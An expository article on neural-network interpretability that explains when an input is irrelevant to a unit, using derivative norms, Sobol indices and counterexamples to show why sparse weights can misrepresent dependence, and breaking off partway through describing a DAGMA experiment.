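# Parameter sparsity and interpretable units: reading off which inputs a neural network unit depends on

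## What is a learned unit, and why ask which inputs it depends on?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. It takes a list of inputs, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and computes an output, such as which digit the image shows. It contains many small components called units, each of which computes a single number from several others. The most familiar kind of unit is the artificial neuron.

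Training on examples, rather than an engineer, determines what a unit responds to. A trained unit usually has some connection to every input it could use. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), each neuron in an ordinary network has thousands of connections. Many of them may do nothing important, but it is hard to tell which from their strengths alone.

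One proposed remedy is to penalize the parameters that make a unit sensitive to an input, so that training drives most of those parameters to zero. The inputs whose parameters remain nonzero may then form a list short enough to read.

### Units and layers

The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) writes a neuron with d inputs as

u(x) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d + b)

The neuron multiplies each input by its own weight w, adds up the products, and adds a constant b, the bias. It then applies σ, a fixed nonlinear function. Without σ, any stack of neurons would collapse into one big weighted sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU (despite the name, only the function and not the whole neuron):

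ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

ReLU leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative sums to zero. Large language models mostly use smoother variants of it. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues, 2025) points out that these variants shrink small values without cutting them off at zero.

A weight of exactly zero amounts to having no connection at all. That is the fact the whole approach rests on, and it comes with a complication, because units sit in layers. Units in the first layer take the network's original inputs. Units in the second layer take the outputs of the first, and so on. Take two first-layer units and one second-layer unit:

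h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₃)

u = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂)

The unit u has a fan-in of 2, meaning that two nonzero weights lead directly into it. But substituting the first two lines into the third shows that u depends on three original inputs. The gap widens quickly with depth. If every unit has a fan-in of 2, a unit ten layers up can depend on 1,024 original inputs, more than the number of pixels in a small image. A unit's "inputs" can therefore mean either the units directly below it or the inputs to the whole network, and having few of the first does not guarantee having few of the second.

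### Why a short list helps

Suppose a unit has three inputs and each is either 0 or 1. Then there are only eight possible situations, and a table can hold all of them. Here is the full behaviour of the unit ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1):

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum before ReLU | Unit's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
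| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A person can read the unit's behavior from this table. The unit is 0 whenever x₁ is 0, and its value is 1 + x₂ − x₃ when x₁ is 1. We can also tell from the table which inputs the unit depends on, without looking at the weights. For example, going from row (1, 0, 0) to row (1, 0, 1) changes only x₃, and the value drops from 1 to 0, so the unit depends on x₃. Roughly speaking, an input is irrelevant if changing it alone never changes the unit's value.

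Each additional binary input doubles the number of rows in the table. Ten inputs need 1,024 rows and twenty need 1,048,576, which is too many for a person to read, though a computer can process them easily. The table soon becomes too large for a computer as well, and it does so with fewer inputs if they are not binary. Akhauri (2019), in *Exposing Hardware Building Blocks to Machine Learning Frameworks*, calculated that the table for a neuron with just three inputs would take about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ bits of storage if each input and the output had 16 bits of precision.

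Any neuron whose inputs take finitely many values is equivalent to a table with 2^X rows, where X is the total number of input bits, however complicated the arithmetic inside. *LogicNets* (Umuroglu, Akhauri and colleagues, 2020) uses this equivalence to build whole networks in hardware. It trains networks with a handful of inputs per neuron, then replaces every neuron with its table, with no loss in the conversion. Units with so few inputs can still be useful. On a particle-physics task, sorting jets of particles into five classes, a small network with three inputs for most neurons was right 67.8% of the time, and a larger one with four inputs was right 71.8% of the time.

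LogicNets was designed for speed, however, and four inputs of 3 bits each already produce a table of 4,096 rows. A machine can check every row, but that is too many for a person to read comfortably. The connections were also chosen at random and fixed before training. To learn which inputs matter, training has to choose the connections.

### Why ordinary training does not produce one

Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, averaged over the examples. For each weight, the training program computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It usually computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples, and it repeats the step many thousands of times.

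Nothing in this procedure favours a weight of zero over a weight that does no harm. The plainest case comes from Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024), in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the corner pixels have the value zero in every image. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the input it multiplies. If that input is always zero, so is the gradient, and the weight keeps its random starting value for good. A reader who took a large weight as a sign of importance would be reading noise. (The weight is not quite harmless either. Show the network an image with a smudge in the corner and the neuron's value will change.)

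Inputs that do vary, but have no bearing on the answer, keep their weights for a different reason. For networks without a nonlinearity, Beneventano and colleagues proved that each training step on the full dataset multiplies the weight on such an input by

1 − η · a · (average of x² over the data)

where η is the step size and a measures how strongly the later layers use the neuron in question. For small steps the factor is at most one, so the weight shrinks or stays put. But the later layers are changing as well. If they stop using the neuron first, a becomes zero, the factor becomes one, and the first-layer weight stays wherever it had got to. The network as a whole no longer depends on the input. The neuron in the first layer still does.

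This is common. In a simplified network where each input has its own chain of weights, the probability that full-dataset training removes every irrelevant input in the first layer is below (1/depth)^n, where n is the number of irrelevant inputs. With two layers and ten irrelevant inputs, that is less than one in a thousand.

Small batches help because they add further shrinkage in proportion to the step size divided by the batch size. In one experiment, the target was the sine of a sum of a few inputs, and the other inputs were irrelevant. All the networks reached similar losses, but those trained on smaller batches had first-layer weights that picked out the right inputs. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight by a small percentage at every step, deals with both kinds of leftover. It makes the unneeded first-layer weights shrink exponentially fast, even in ReLU networks,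 where some of them can otherwise grow.

A weight that shrinks exponentially never reaches exactly zero, just as a number repeatedly reduced by 1% never does. This is why even a well-trained network tends to have small nonzero weights on inputs that do not matter.

### Penalties, and counting versus summing

Weight decay is one example of a penalty, a term that depends only on the parameters and that the developer adds to the loss. Training then minimises

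loss + λ · penalty(w)

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training. As λ grows, training gives up accuracy on the examples in exchange for weights with a lower penalty.

Weight decay corresponds to the L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights. L0, the number of nonzero weights, and L1, the sum of the weights' absolute values, matter more for removing inputs. These two can rank units in opposite orders. A unit with weights (3, 0, 0) has an L0 of 1 and an L1 of 3, while a unit with weights (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has an L0 of 3 and an L1 of only 0.3. A short list of inputs requires a low L0.

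L0 is hard to minimise. The count jumps when a weight leaves zero and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient gives no direction to move in. One solution is to replace the count with a smooth approximation, as *Interval and fuzzy physics-augmented neural networks (iPANN and fPANN) for uncertainty quantification* (2026) does for modelling materials. Another is to use L1, which Google's machine-learning course page *L1 regularization* describes as an approximation to L0 that is much easier to compute with.

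The L1 penalty can make weights exactly zero because it pulls on a weight with the same strength however small the weight is. The L2 penalty pulls in proportion to the weight's size, so its pull fades as the weight shrinks. Fleuret's lecture slides, *L2 and L1 penalties*, state that for a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, a weight is exactly zero at the L1 optimum if the slope of the loss at zero is smaller than λ in magnitude. Their example is the one-weight loss (w − 1)² + (w − 1)³/6, which is lowest at w = 1 and has a slope of −3/2 at w = 0. Once λ passes 3/2, the L1 penalty puts the minimum exactly at zero. Under L2, the minimum moves closer to zero as λ grows but never reaches it.

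Fleuret also trained a small image network on 1,000 MNIST digits with L1 penalties of several strengths. With no penalty, the test error was 6.4%. At λ = 0.00005, 10.6% of the weights were exactly zero and the error rose only to 6.8%. At λ = 0.0002, 61.9% of the weights were zero and the error was 10.1%. At λ = 0.0005, 93.9% were zero and the network got about half the digits wrong. An input disappears from a network only when every weight leading out of it is zero. A plain L1 penalty can scatter its zeros so that every pixel keeps a connection somewhere, so setting many weights to zero need not remove any inputs.

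### Sparse weights and sparse activations

"Sparse" has two meanings in this literature, and only one of them bears directly on which inputs a unit depends on. Consider two units with the same four binary inputs:

A = ReLU(2x₁ + 1)

B = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3.5)

Unit A has weight sparsity because three of its four weights are zero, though its output is never zero. Unit B has no zero weights, but it outputs zero in all 16 possible situations except the one where every input is 1. A network in which most units behave like B has activation sparsity. Knowing that B usually outputs zero doesn't rule out any of its inputs, and it depends on all four.

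Weight sparsity is fixed once training ends, whereas activation sparsity depends on the input, as *Sparsing Law* (2024) notes in comparing ways to make language models more efficient. A model can have both. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, the sparsest language models have about 1 in 1,000 weights and 1 in 4 activations nonzero. *SPARLING* (2023) had assumed that sparse parameters make models interpretable only when the models have one or two layers.

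### What has to be settled

Pruning a network, which means deleting many of its weights, can show which inputs it doesn't need. *Sparsity and interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a network trained to balance a pole on a moving cart. After pruning, the cart's velocity had no influence on the network, which still got the maximum score. But a network with fewer weights isn't always easier to understand. In the same post, an MNIST network with 2% of its weights left was still a tangle when drawn as a diagram. A version with 95% of its weights was easier to follow because its first layer was left whole and that layer's weights could be displayed as pictures.

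The main alternative is post-hoc attribution, which leaves training unchanged and scores how much each input, such as a pixel, mattered to one prediction of a trained model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that these scores are not guaranteed to match what the model computes, because the model was not trained to support them.

This raises three questions. Do penalties produce units with few effective inputs (inputs that can change the unit's value by more than a stated tolerance), or do they mostly produce small weights and zeros that don't reduce the number of effective inputs? When an input looks irrelevant, can anyone verify that it is irrelevant in every case of interest, not just in the examples at hand? And what does a developer gain over scoring the inputs of an existing network, given that the penalty may reduce accuracy and the network must be retrained?

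## What does it mean for an input to be irrelevant to a unit?

Under the rough definition given earlier, an input is irrelevant to a unit if changing that input alone never changes the unit's value. This is the strictest sense of the word. More loosely, people also call an input irrelevant if its effect is small on average, if other inputs carry the same information, or if it made no difference to one particular output. An input can be irrelevant in one of these senses and important in another.

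### Functional independence

Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, give the strict sense a precise form. A function f does not depend on input k if some function g, which never receives x_k, always gives the same value:

f(x₁, …, x_d) = g(all the inputs except x_k)

An input x_k is irrelevant to a unit f if varying x_k never changes f's value, whatever values the other inputs are fixed at. In a weighted sum, an input is irrelevant exactly when its weight is zero, as with x₂ in 2x₁ + 0x₂.

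"Always" needs a domain, the set of input combinations under consideration. Take the unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5). If both inputs range from 0 to 1, the unit depends on both. If they range only from 0 to 0.7, the same unit with the same weights depends on neither, because the sum never reaches 1.5 and the output is always zero.

When every combination of input values is in the domain, there is exactly one minimal set of inputs that determines the output everywhere, and every input outside it is irrelevant everywhere. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) proved this for functions with binary inputs and outputs. You can therefore remove irrelevant inputs in any order and end up with the same set. If x₁ and x₂ are each irrelevant, changing both leaves the output the same, because you can change x₁ first and then x₂. This argument requires the intermediate point, with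 the new x₁ and the old x₂, to be in the domain.

### When a zero derivative proves irrelevance

Checking the definition directly would mean comparing infinitely many pairs of points, but we can use derivatives instead. The partial derivative ∂f/∂x_k is the rate at which f changes as x_k changes and the other inputs stay fixed. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that if f is continuously differentiable (its derivatives exist everywhere and have no jumps), then f is independent of x_k if and only if ∂f/∂x_k is zero at every point.

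One direction is immediate. If f equals a function that does not contain x_k, its derivative with respect to x_k is zero.

For the other direction, suppose the derivative is zero everywhere, and take any two points a and b that differ only in input k. Move in a straight line from a to b, so that the position at time t is a + t(b − a), with t going from 0 to 1. The fundamental theorem of calculus gives the total change in f:

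f(b) − f(a) = ∫₀¹ (b_k − a_k) · ∂f/∂x_k(a + t(b − a)) dt

The integral contains only the derivative with respect to x_k, because no other input changes along the line. That derivative is zero all along the line, so the integral is zero and f(a) = f(b). Since a and b could be any two points that differ only in x_k, f does not depend on x_k.

The proof requires that integrating the derivative along the line gives the change in f and that the line stays inside the domain, but either condition can fail.

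A step function breaks the first condition. Let f(x) be 0 for negative x and 1 otherwise. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at x = 0, where it is undefined, yet f depends on x. Requiring f to be continuous does not fix this. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (Roustant, Barthe and Iooss, 2016) gives the example of the Cantor function, which climbs continuously from 0 to 1 although its derivative is zero almost everywhere.

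The theorem as stated does not cover ReLU units, because they have kinks, but its conclusion still holds for them. A ReLU network is continuous and consists of finitely many linear pieces, so integrating its slope along a line still gives the change in its output. The conclusion can fail for a unit that rounds its output to a few bits, as the units in LogicNets do. Such a unit computes a step function, so its slope is zero almost everywhere, however much it depends on its inputs.

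The second condition fails when the domain has gaps. Rosasco, Villa and colleagues (2012), in *Nonparametric Sparsity and Regularization*, give the example of data that lie only in the intervals from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2, with f equal to −1 on the left interval and 1 on the right. The derivative is zero at every data point, but x completely determines the value of f. Requiring f to be smooth doesn't help, because a smooth function can make the whole change within the gap. Binary inputs are an extreme case. For example, 3x² − 2x³ has zero slope at x = 0 and x = 1, but it rises from 0 to 1 between them.

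Rosasco and colleagues say that the problem goes away if f is continuously differentiable and the data region is connected. This is true with one input, but an example in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) shows that it can fail with two. The region in the example is connected but has a gap in its lower half. The function is ((x₂ + 1)² + 1)/2 on the left of the gap and e^x₂ on the right, and the two formulas join smoothly where the two parts meet. Neither formula contains x₁, so the derivative with respect to x₁ is zero throughout. But at x₂ = −½ the function equals 0.625 on the left and about 0.607 on the right, so it does depend on x₁.

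The proof requires that whenever two points in the domain differ only in input k, the line segment between them is also in the domain. A box, in which each input has its own interval and all combinations are allowed, always meets this condition.

### Measuring how much an input matters

A trained unit rarely has derivatives of exactly zero, so researchers want a number for how strongly it depends on each input. Zheng, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Sparse Nonparametric DAGs*, needed one to work out which variables in a system depend directly on which others. They used the L2 norm of the partial derivative:

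‖∂f/∂x_k‖ = √( ∫ (∂f/∂x_k)² dx ), taken over the whole input space

The integral of (∂f/∂x_k)² over the whole input space is zero exactly when f does not depend on x_k, but it is a poor measure of how much f depends on x_k. For example, the function 2x₁ has a slope of 2 in x₁ everywhere, so the integral is infinite. Zheng and colleagues avoid infinities by assuming that f and its derivatives have finite square integrals, but this assumption excludes too much. If f does not vary with x_k, f² is constant along every infinite line in the x_k direction, so its integral is infinite unless f is zero. Taken literally, the assumption allows only the zero function to be independent of an input. This problem does not arise on a bounded box.

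Waxman, Butler and Djurić (2024), in *DAGMA-DCE*, instead weight the integral by the distribution of the data, a measure that Rosasco and colleagues had already used for choosing variables. In practice it is an average over N examples:

√( (1/N) · Σ (∂f/∂x_k at example n)² )

For 2x₁ this gives 2, as it should. Waxman and colleagues argue that a model's behavior matters little where data almost never occur.

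The strength of that argument depends on what the list of inputs is for. Take ReLU(x − 10) and data between 0 and 1. The weighted norm is zero, while the unweighted norm over the whole line is infinite, because the slope is 1 everywhere past 10. Someone who only wants to describe the unit's behaviour on ordinary data can drop x, but someone worried about unusual inputs has to keep it, and should compute the unweighted norm on a box large enough to include those inputs.

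Even when weighted by the data, the norm can still depend on how the unit would behave outside the data, because a derivative measures how the output would change if an input changed, whether or not that input ever does. For example, if a linear unit has a leftover weight of 0.5 on one of MNIST's always-zero corner pixels, the slope for that pixel is 0.5 at every image, so the weighted norm is also 0.5.

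Statisticians who study large simulations often prefer to measure how much of the output's variance an input accounts for, alone or in combination with others. This is the total Sobol index. According to *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis* (2024), it is zero if and only if the function does not depend on the input. When inputs vary independently, Roustant and colleagues connect it to the weighted derivative norm:

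total Sobol index of input k ≤ C · (weighted norm)² / (variance of f)

The constant C depends only on that input's distribution, and is 1 for a standard normal. For f = x₁ + x₂ with standard normal inputs, the bound for each input is ½, which is also the true value.

So an input with a small derivative norm must account for a small share of the variance, but an input with a large norm may also account for a small share. If f = x₁ + 0.01·sin(1000x₂), with both inputs uniform between 0 and 1, the norm is about 7 for x₂ and 1 for x₁, yet x₂ accounts for less than 0.1% of the variance. *On weighted Poincaré inequalities for multivariate Liouville distributions* (2026) notes that practitioners therefore use derivative measures mainly to screen out inputs that do not matter, and rarely use them alone to measure influence. Screening can also fail when the domain has a gap. For data spread evenly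 over the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, no finite C makes the bound hold.

### Inputs that carry the same information

Suppose x₁ equals x₂ in every training example, and the right answer is their common value. All of the following functions then fit the data perfectly:

| Function | Value at (1, 1) | Value at (1, 0) | Derivative norm for x₁ | Derivative norm for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
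| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5x₁ − 4x₂ | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The functions depend on different inputs, and no amount of such data can show which function is right. A model that has either x₁ or x₂ has no predictive need for the other, meaning that it can predict just as well without it. Predictive need is a property of the data, unlike functional dependence, which is a property of the function.

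The total Sobol index has a different meaning when inputs are dependent. *An approximation theoretic perspective of the Sobol' indices with dependent variables* (2018) characterises it as the error of the best approximation to f that uses only the remaining inputs. For f = x₁ in this dataset, the index of x₁ is zero because x₂ is a perfect substitute, and the index of x₂ is also zero. Either input can be dropped without adding error, but dropping both leaves a large error. The one-at-a-time argument fails because its intermediate point, with a new x₁ and an old x₂, never occurs in the data.

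If the domain contains only the data, the strict definition also gives the silly result that f = x₁ depends on neither input, even though f varies. No two examples differ in x₁ alone, so it is trivially true that changing x₁ alone never changes f, and the same holds for x₂. For f to count as depending on x₁ and not on x₂, the domain has to include combinations of x₁ and x₂ that the data lack.

People who score the importance of inputs disagree about whether to allow such combinations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the two camps. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favour forcing an input to a new value, arguing that merely observing it confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland reply that forcing inputs tests the model on combinations that never arise. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues say the choice should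 depend on the application, which seems right. A hospital deciding whether it can stop running a blood test should ask about predictive need. Someone trying to read what a unit computes needs functional dependence, and has to accept a domain that includes combinations absent from the data.

### Irrelevant here or irrelevant everywhere

Let f = x₁ AND x₂, with binary inputs. When x₂ = 0 the output is 0 whatever x₁ is, so x₁ is locally irrelevant there. When x₂ = 1 the output equals x₁. Globally, then, x₁ is relevant. Bassan and colleagues show that global irrelevance requires local irrelevance at every point, so one counterexample is enough to refute it. (Formal work on explaining single predictions uses local notions of this kind, and there the minimal set of inputs need not be unique.)

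A derivative of zero at one point is weaker still, because it describes only the effect of very small changes from that point. The unit ReLU(x − 1) has a derivative of zero at x = 0, but its value is 2 at x = 3.

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much this matters inside a language model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a short list of active features from a large dictionary. They trained one autoencoder on the inputs to a layer of neurons and another on its outputs, and penalised the derivatives of the output features with respect to the input features. The method does not make these derivatives exactly zero for active features, so Farnik and colleagues counted how many exceeded a threshold such as 0.01.

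They then made a large change, subtracting 1 from incoming features whose median value was 2.5. For 97.7% of 10 million pairs of features, the outgoing feature changed by almost exactly the amount predicted from the derivative. This is good evidence that the layer is close to linear in these features, but it does not show that small derivatives can always be trusted. Each word or word fragment has 32 active features on each side, which makes 1,024 pairs, so an error rate of 2.3% means about 24 wrong predictions per word or fragment. The method also sets the derivative to zero for any incoming feature that is switched off, so the test does not show what would happen if such a feature switched on.

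### Counting effective inputs

For a tolerance τ, the number of effective inputs is

N(τ) = the number of inputs k for which changing x_k alone can change f by more than τ, somewhere in the domain

Rosasco and colleagues used an earlier relative of this count, the number of inputs whose weighted derivative norm is not zero. One can also count the inputs whose derivative norm exceeds τ, but the two methods can disagree. Take

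f = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.02x₃

with every input between 0 and 1. The largest changes that the three inputs can produce are 3, 0.5 and 0.02. The number of effective inputs is therefore three at a tolerance of 0.01, two at 0.1 and one at 1. Now keep the tolerance at 0.1 and alter the set-up:

| Set-up | Inputs with a derivative norm above 0.1 | Inputs that can change f by more than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 2 |
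| x₂ in smaller units, so that it runs from 0 to 10 and its weight is 0.05 | 1 | 2 |
| Same formula, but x₃ may run from 0 to 10 | 2 | 3 |

Measuring x₂ in different units doesn't change how the unit behaves, but it removes an input from the derivative count. Roustant and colleagues give a more extreme example. If you replace each standard normal input in x₁ + x₂ by its percentile, the derivative measure goes from 1 to infinity, while each input still accounts for half the variance. Widening the range of x₃ does change what can happen, and only the count based on changes in f reflects it.

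The scale of the output matters too. Multiplying a ReLU unit's output by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's function unchanged. But changes in the unit's output become 100 times larger, so inputs whose effects were below the tolerance may exceed it. A relative tolerance avoids this. Roustant and colleagues suggest treating an input as non-influential if its total Sobol index is below, say, 5%. With independent, uniform inputs, the indices in the example are about 97.3%, 2.7% and 0.004%, which leaves one effective input.

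A share of variance can understate the effect of a rare event because it averages over all cases. Let x₁ be a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and let x₂ be an alarm that is 1 once in 10,000 cases and 0 otherwise. In f = x₁ + 5x₂, the alarm accounts for about 1% of the variance, which is below the 5% cutoff. But when the alarm goes off, it raises f by 5, while x₁ never changes f by more than 1.

Any tolerance above zero also ignores small effects that can add up. If f is 0.05 times the sum of 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1, no single input can change it by more than 0.05, so at a tolerance of 0.1 it has no effective inputs, even though its value can be anything from 0 to 50. On a box, the combined effect of the dropped inputs is at most the sum of the largest changes that each can make alone. Anyone who publishes a short list of effective inputs should publish that sum with it.

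### What a claim of irrelevance has to state

A claim that an input is irrelevant to a unit must specify the domain, the tolerance, and whether the tolerance applies to the largest change or to an average. It must also specify which layer the input belongs to. For example, let h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and u = h₁ + h₂. The unit u depends on both h₁ and h₂, but it equals 2x₁, so x₂ is irrelevant to it.

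The choice of layer also affects the domain. Let x run from −1 to 1, with h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x) and u = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1.5). If h₁ and h₂ could each take any value from 0 to 1 independently, u would depend on both. But h₁ and h₂ are never both positive, so their sum never exceeds 1. Over the values they can actually take, u is always zero and depends on neither.

A complete claim of irrelevance might be, "When every pixel is between 0 and 1, changing pixel 40 alone never changes this second-layer unit's output by more than 0.01."

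## When do a unit's weights show which inputs it depends on?

The simplest way to support a claim like the one about pixel 40 would be to read it off the weights, and this nearly works for a unit in the first layer. If the unit's weight on x₃ is zero, the unit doesn't depend on x₃. If the weight is nonzero and the domain is a box, a ReLU unit depends on x₃ unless the sum inside the ReLU is never positive, in which case the unit is always zero. Dependence is harder to read off for units in later layers, because the effects of several nonzero weights can cancel.

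### What a column of zeros guarantees

The first-layer weights form a matrix with one row for each first-layer unit and one column for each input. The column for x_k holds every weight leading out of x_k. If that column is all zeros, no first-layer unit changes when x_k changes. The later layers then receive the same numbers, so nothing in the network depends on x_k. This holds for any nonlinearity, depth and domain, and checking it requires no data.

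It requires that x_k has no other path into the network. Germain, Gregor and colleagues (2015), in *MADE*, built networks in which each output can depend only on inputs earlier in a chosen order. They also connected the inputs directly to the outputs, so they had to set some of those direct weights to zero as well.

The converse is false: an input can be irrelevant although its column is not zero. Take four first-layer units and one output:

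h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)

h₃ = ReLU(x₂)

h₄ = ReLU(−x₂)

output = h₁ − h₂ − h₃ + h₄

For any number z, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. So h₁ − h₂ is x₁ + x₂, and h₃ − h₄ is x₂. The output is (x₁ + x₂) − x₂, which is x₁. Here is what happens when x₁ stays at 2 and x₂ varies:

| x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

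The weights leading out of x₂ are 1, −1, 1 and −1, so its column has a norm (length) of √4 = 2. The weights leading out of x₁ are 1, −1, 0 and 0, so its column has a norm of √2, or about 1.41. Ranking the inputs by norm would put x₂ first, even though it is irrelevant.

Training is unlikely to produce an exact cancellation like this one, because a small change to the weights can break it. If the weight from x₂ to h₃ were 1.01 instead of 1, the output for positive x₂ would be x₁ − 0.01x₂, which depends on x₂. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) defines "generic" weights, which exclude accidental cancellations, and any network has generic weights arbitrarily close to its own. But the network with the 1.01 weight is nearly as misleading as the original, because its column for x₂ still has a norm of about 2, while x₂ has at most a hundredth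 of the effect of x₁.

Silent units are a more robust cause of the same problem. For example, the unit ReLU(−ReLU(x₁) − 1) doesn't depend on x₁, even though both of its weights are nonzero. Its output is always zero because the number inside the outer ReLU is never above −1, and it stays zero when the weights change slightly.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) lists further ways to change a network's weights without changing its function. One is to add hidden units with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, which can make the column of an irrelevant input as large as you like. Another is to duplicate hidden units and halve the outgoing weights of both copies. Doing this to every first-layer unit increases the norm of every column by 41%.

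### Rewriting a network so that the column is zero

An irrelevant input can have a nonzero column, but there is always a network that computes the same function with that column set to zero. Proposition 1 of Zheng and colleagues states that the functions a network can compute without depending on x_k are the same as those a network can compute with column k of its first layer set to zero.

One half is the guarantee above, that a zero column makes the input irrelevant. For the other half, take a network N with first-layer matrix A that computes a function f independent of x_k. The proof has three steps:

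1. Let x̃ be the input x with its k-th entry replaced by zero. The two differ only in input k, so f(x) = f(x̃).
2. Let Ã be the matrix A with column k replaced by zeros. Then Ãx = Ax̃, because the k-th term of every sum is zero on both sides, and all the other terms are the same.
3. The later layers therefore receive the same numbers whether the network uses A on x̃ or Ã on x. So the network with Ã computes f(x̃), which is f(x).

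In the four-unit network, setting the column for x₂ to zero turns h₁ into ReLU(x₁), h₂ into ReLU(−x₁), and h₃ and h₄ into zero. The output is then ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁), which still equals x₁.

Zheng and colleagues leave out the biases, which is harmless when inputs can take any value. On a smaller domain, the first step needs zero to be an allowed value of x_k. Suppose x₁ runs from 0 to 1 and x₂ from 1 to 2, and the output is ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₂). Neither sum is ever negative on this domain, so the output is −x₁, which does not depend on x₂. But deleting the weights on x₂ gives ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(0), which is always zero. Fixing x₂ at a value it can take, such as 1, and moving its contribution into the biases solves the problem. The output is then ReLU(1 − x₁) − ReLU(1), which equals −x₁.

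The proposition lets a network designer require a column of zeros for an input without ruling out any function that is independent of that input. Dinh and Ho (2020), in *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks*, use the same zeroing argument to show that at least one of the networks that fit the truth best has zeros for every irrelevant input.

This result is less useful to someone reading an existing network, since it does not imply that this particular network has the zeros. Waxman and colleagues overlook this distinction in equation 8 of *DAGMA-DCE*, which states as an "exact analytic result" that the derivative norm for an input is zero if and only if the norm of its first-layer weights is zero. The four-unit network is a counterexample, because its derivative with respect to x₂ is zero everywhere but the norm of its weights on x₂ is 2. The claim can also fail with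 smooth nonlinearities. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), satisfies σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, so a network that adds σ(x₂) and σ(−x₂) always outputs 1, even though its weights on x₂ are 1 and −1. Zero weights are sufficient for a zero derivative but not necessary, as Tank, Shojaie and colleagues (2018) also point out in *Neural Granger Causality for Nonlinear Time Series*. The error does not affect the method in *DAGMA-DCE*, which measures the derivatives directly.

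### Why the size of a nonzero weight is a poor guide

In practice, people apply a cutoff and treat small weights as absent. Waxman and colleagues give two lemmas against this.

A sigmoid network can have arbitrarily small first-layer weights on an input and still have an arbitrarily large derivative norm for that input, because later layers can amplify the signal. A sigmoid has a slope of ¼ at zero, so a unit with an incoming weight of 0.001 and an outgoing weight of 4,000,000 gives the output a slope of 1,000 there. Waxman and colleagues concede that training may be unlikely to find such a network.

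The second lemma concerns ReLU networks, where the problem is worse. For any positive number α,

ReLU(αz) = α · ReLU(z)

You can multiply all of a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive α and divide all its outgoing weights by α without changing the network's function. The unit's bias must also be multiplied by α, as *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) states. According to the lemma, the first-layer weights on an input can have any positive norm without changing the function. This requires at least one of those weights to be nonzero, a condition the lemma doesn't state, because rescaling can't change a zero. Sigmoid and tanh units lack this exact symmetry, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes.

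Rescaling can even reverse the order of the inputs. Both of these networks compute ReLU(3x₁) + ReLU(x₂):

| Network | Norm of weights on x₁ | Norm of weights on x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(3x₁) + ReLU(x₂) | 3 | 1 |
| 30 · ReLU(0.1x₁) + 0.1 · ReLU(10x₂) | 0.1 | 10 |

A cutoff of 0.5 would keep x₁ in the first network and drop it from the second. Comparing weights within a single first-layer unit is safer, because rescaling multiplies them all by the same factor, so their ratios don't change.

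Limiting the size of all the weights makes the columns somewhat more informative. Dinh and Ho assume that every parameter lies between −A and A, and that the nonlinearities are very smooth, like tanh. They prove that the column norm of a relevant input has the same positive lower bound in every network that computes the true function. Because the later weights are limited, they can't make up for an arbitrarily small first-layer weight. The proof doesn't give the bound's value, so it can't be used to choose a cutoff. It also adds no limits on the columns of irrelevant inputs, which can be large or zero.

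Waxman and colleagues also tested how well weights track dependence after real training. They used DAGMA, an earlier method for finding which variables in a system directly influence others. DAGMA fits a small network to predict each variable from the others, and takes the norm of each first-layer column as the strength of the corresponding input's influence. The test system had ten variables and about 20 linear influences, whose true coefficients were known and ranged from 0.5 to 2 in magnitude. Each network had one hidden layer of ten units. Waxman and colleagues tried five penalty strengths and kept the one that brought DAGMA's estimates closest to the true coefficients.

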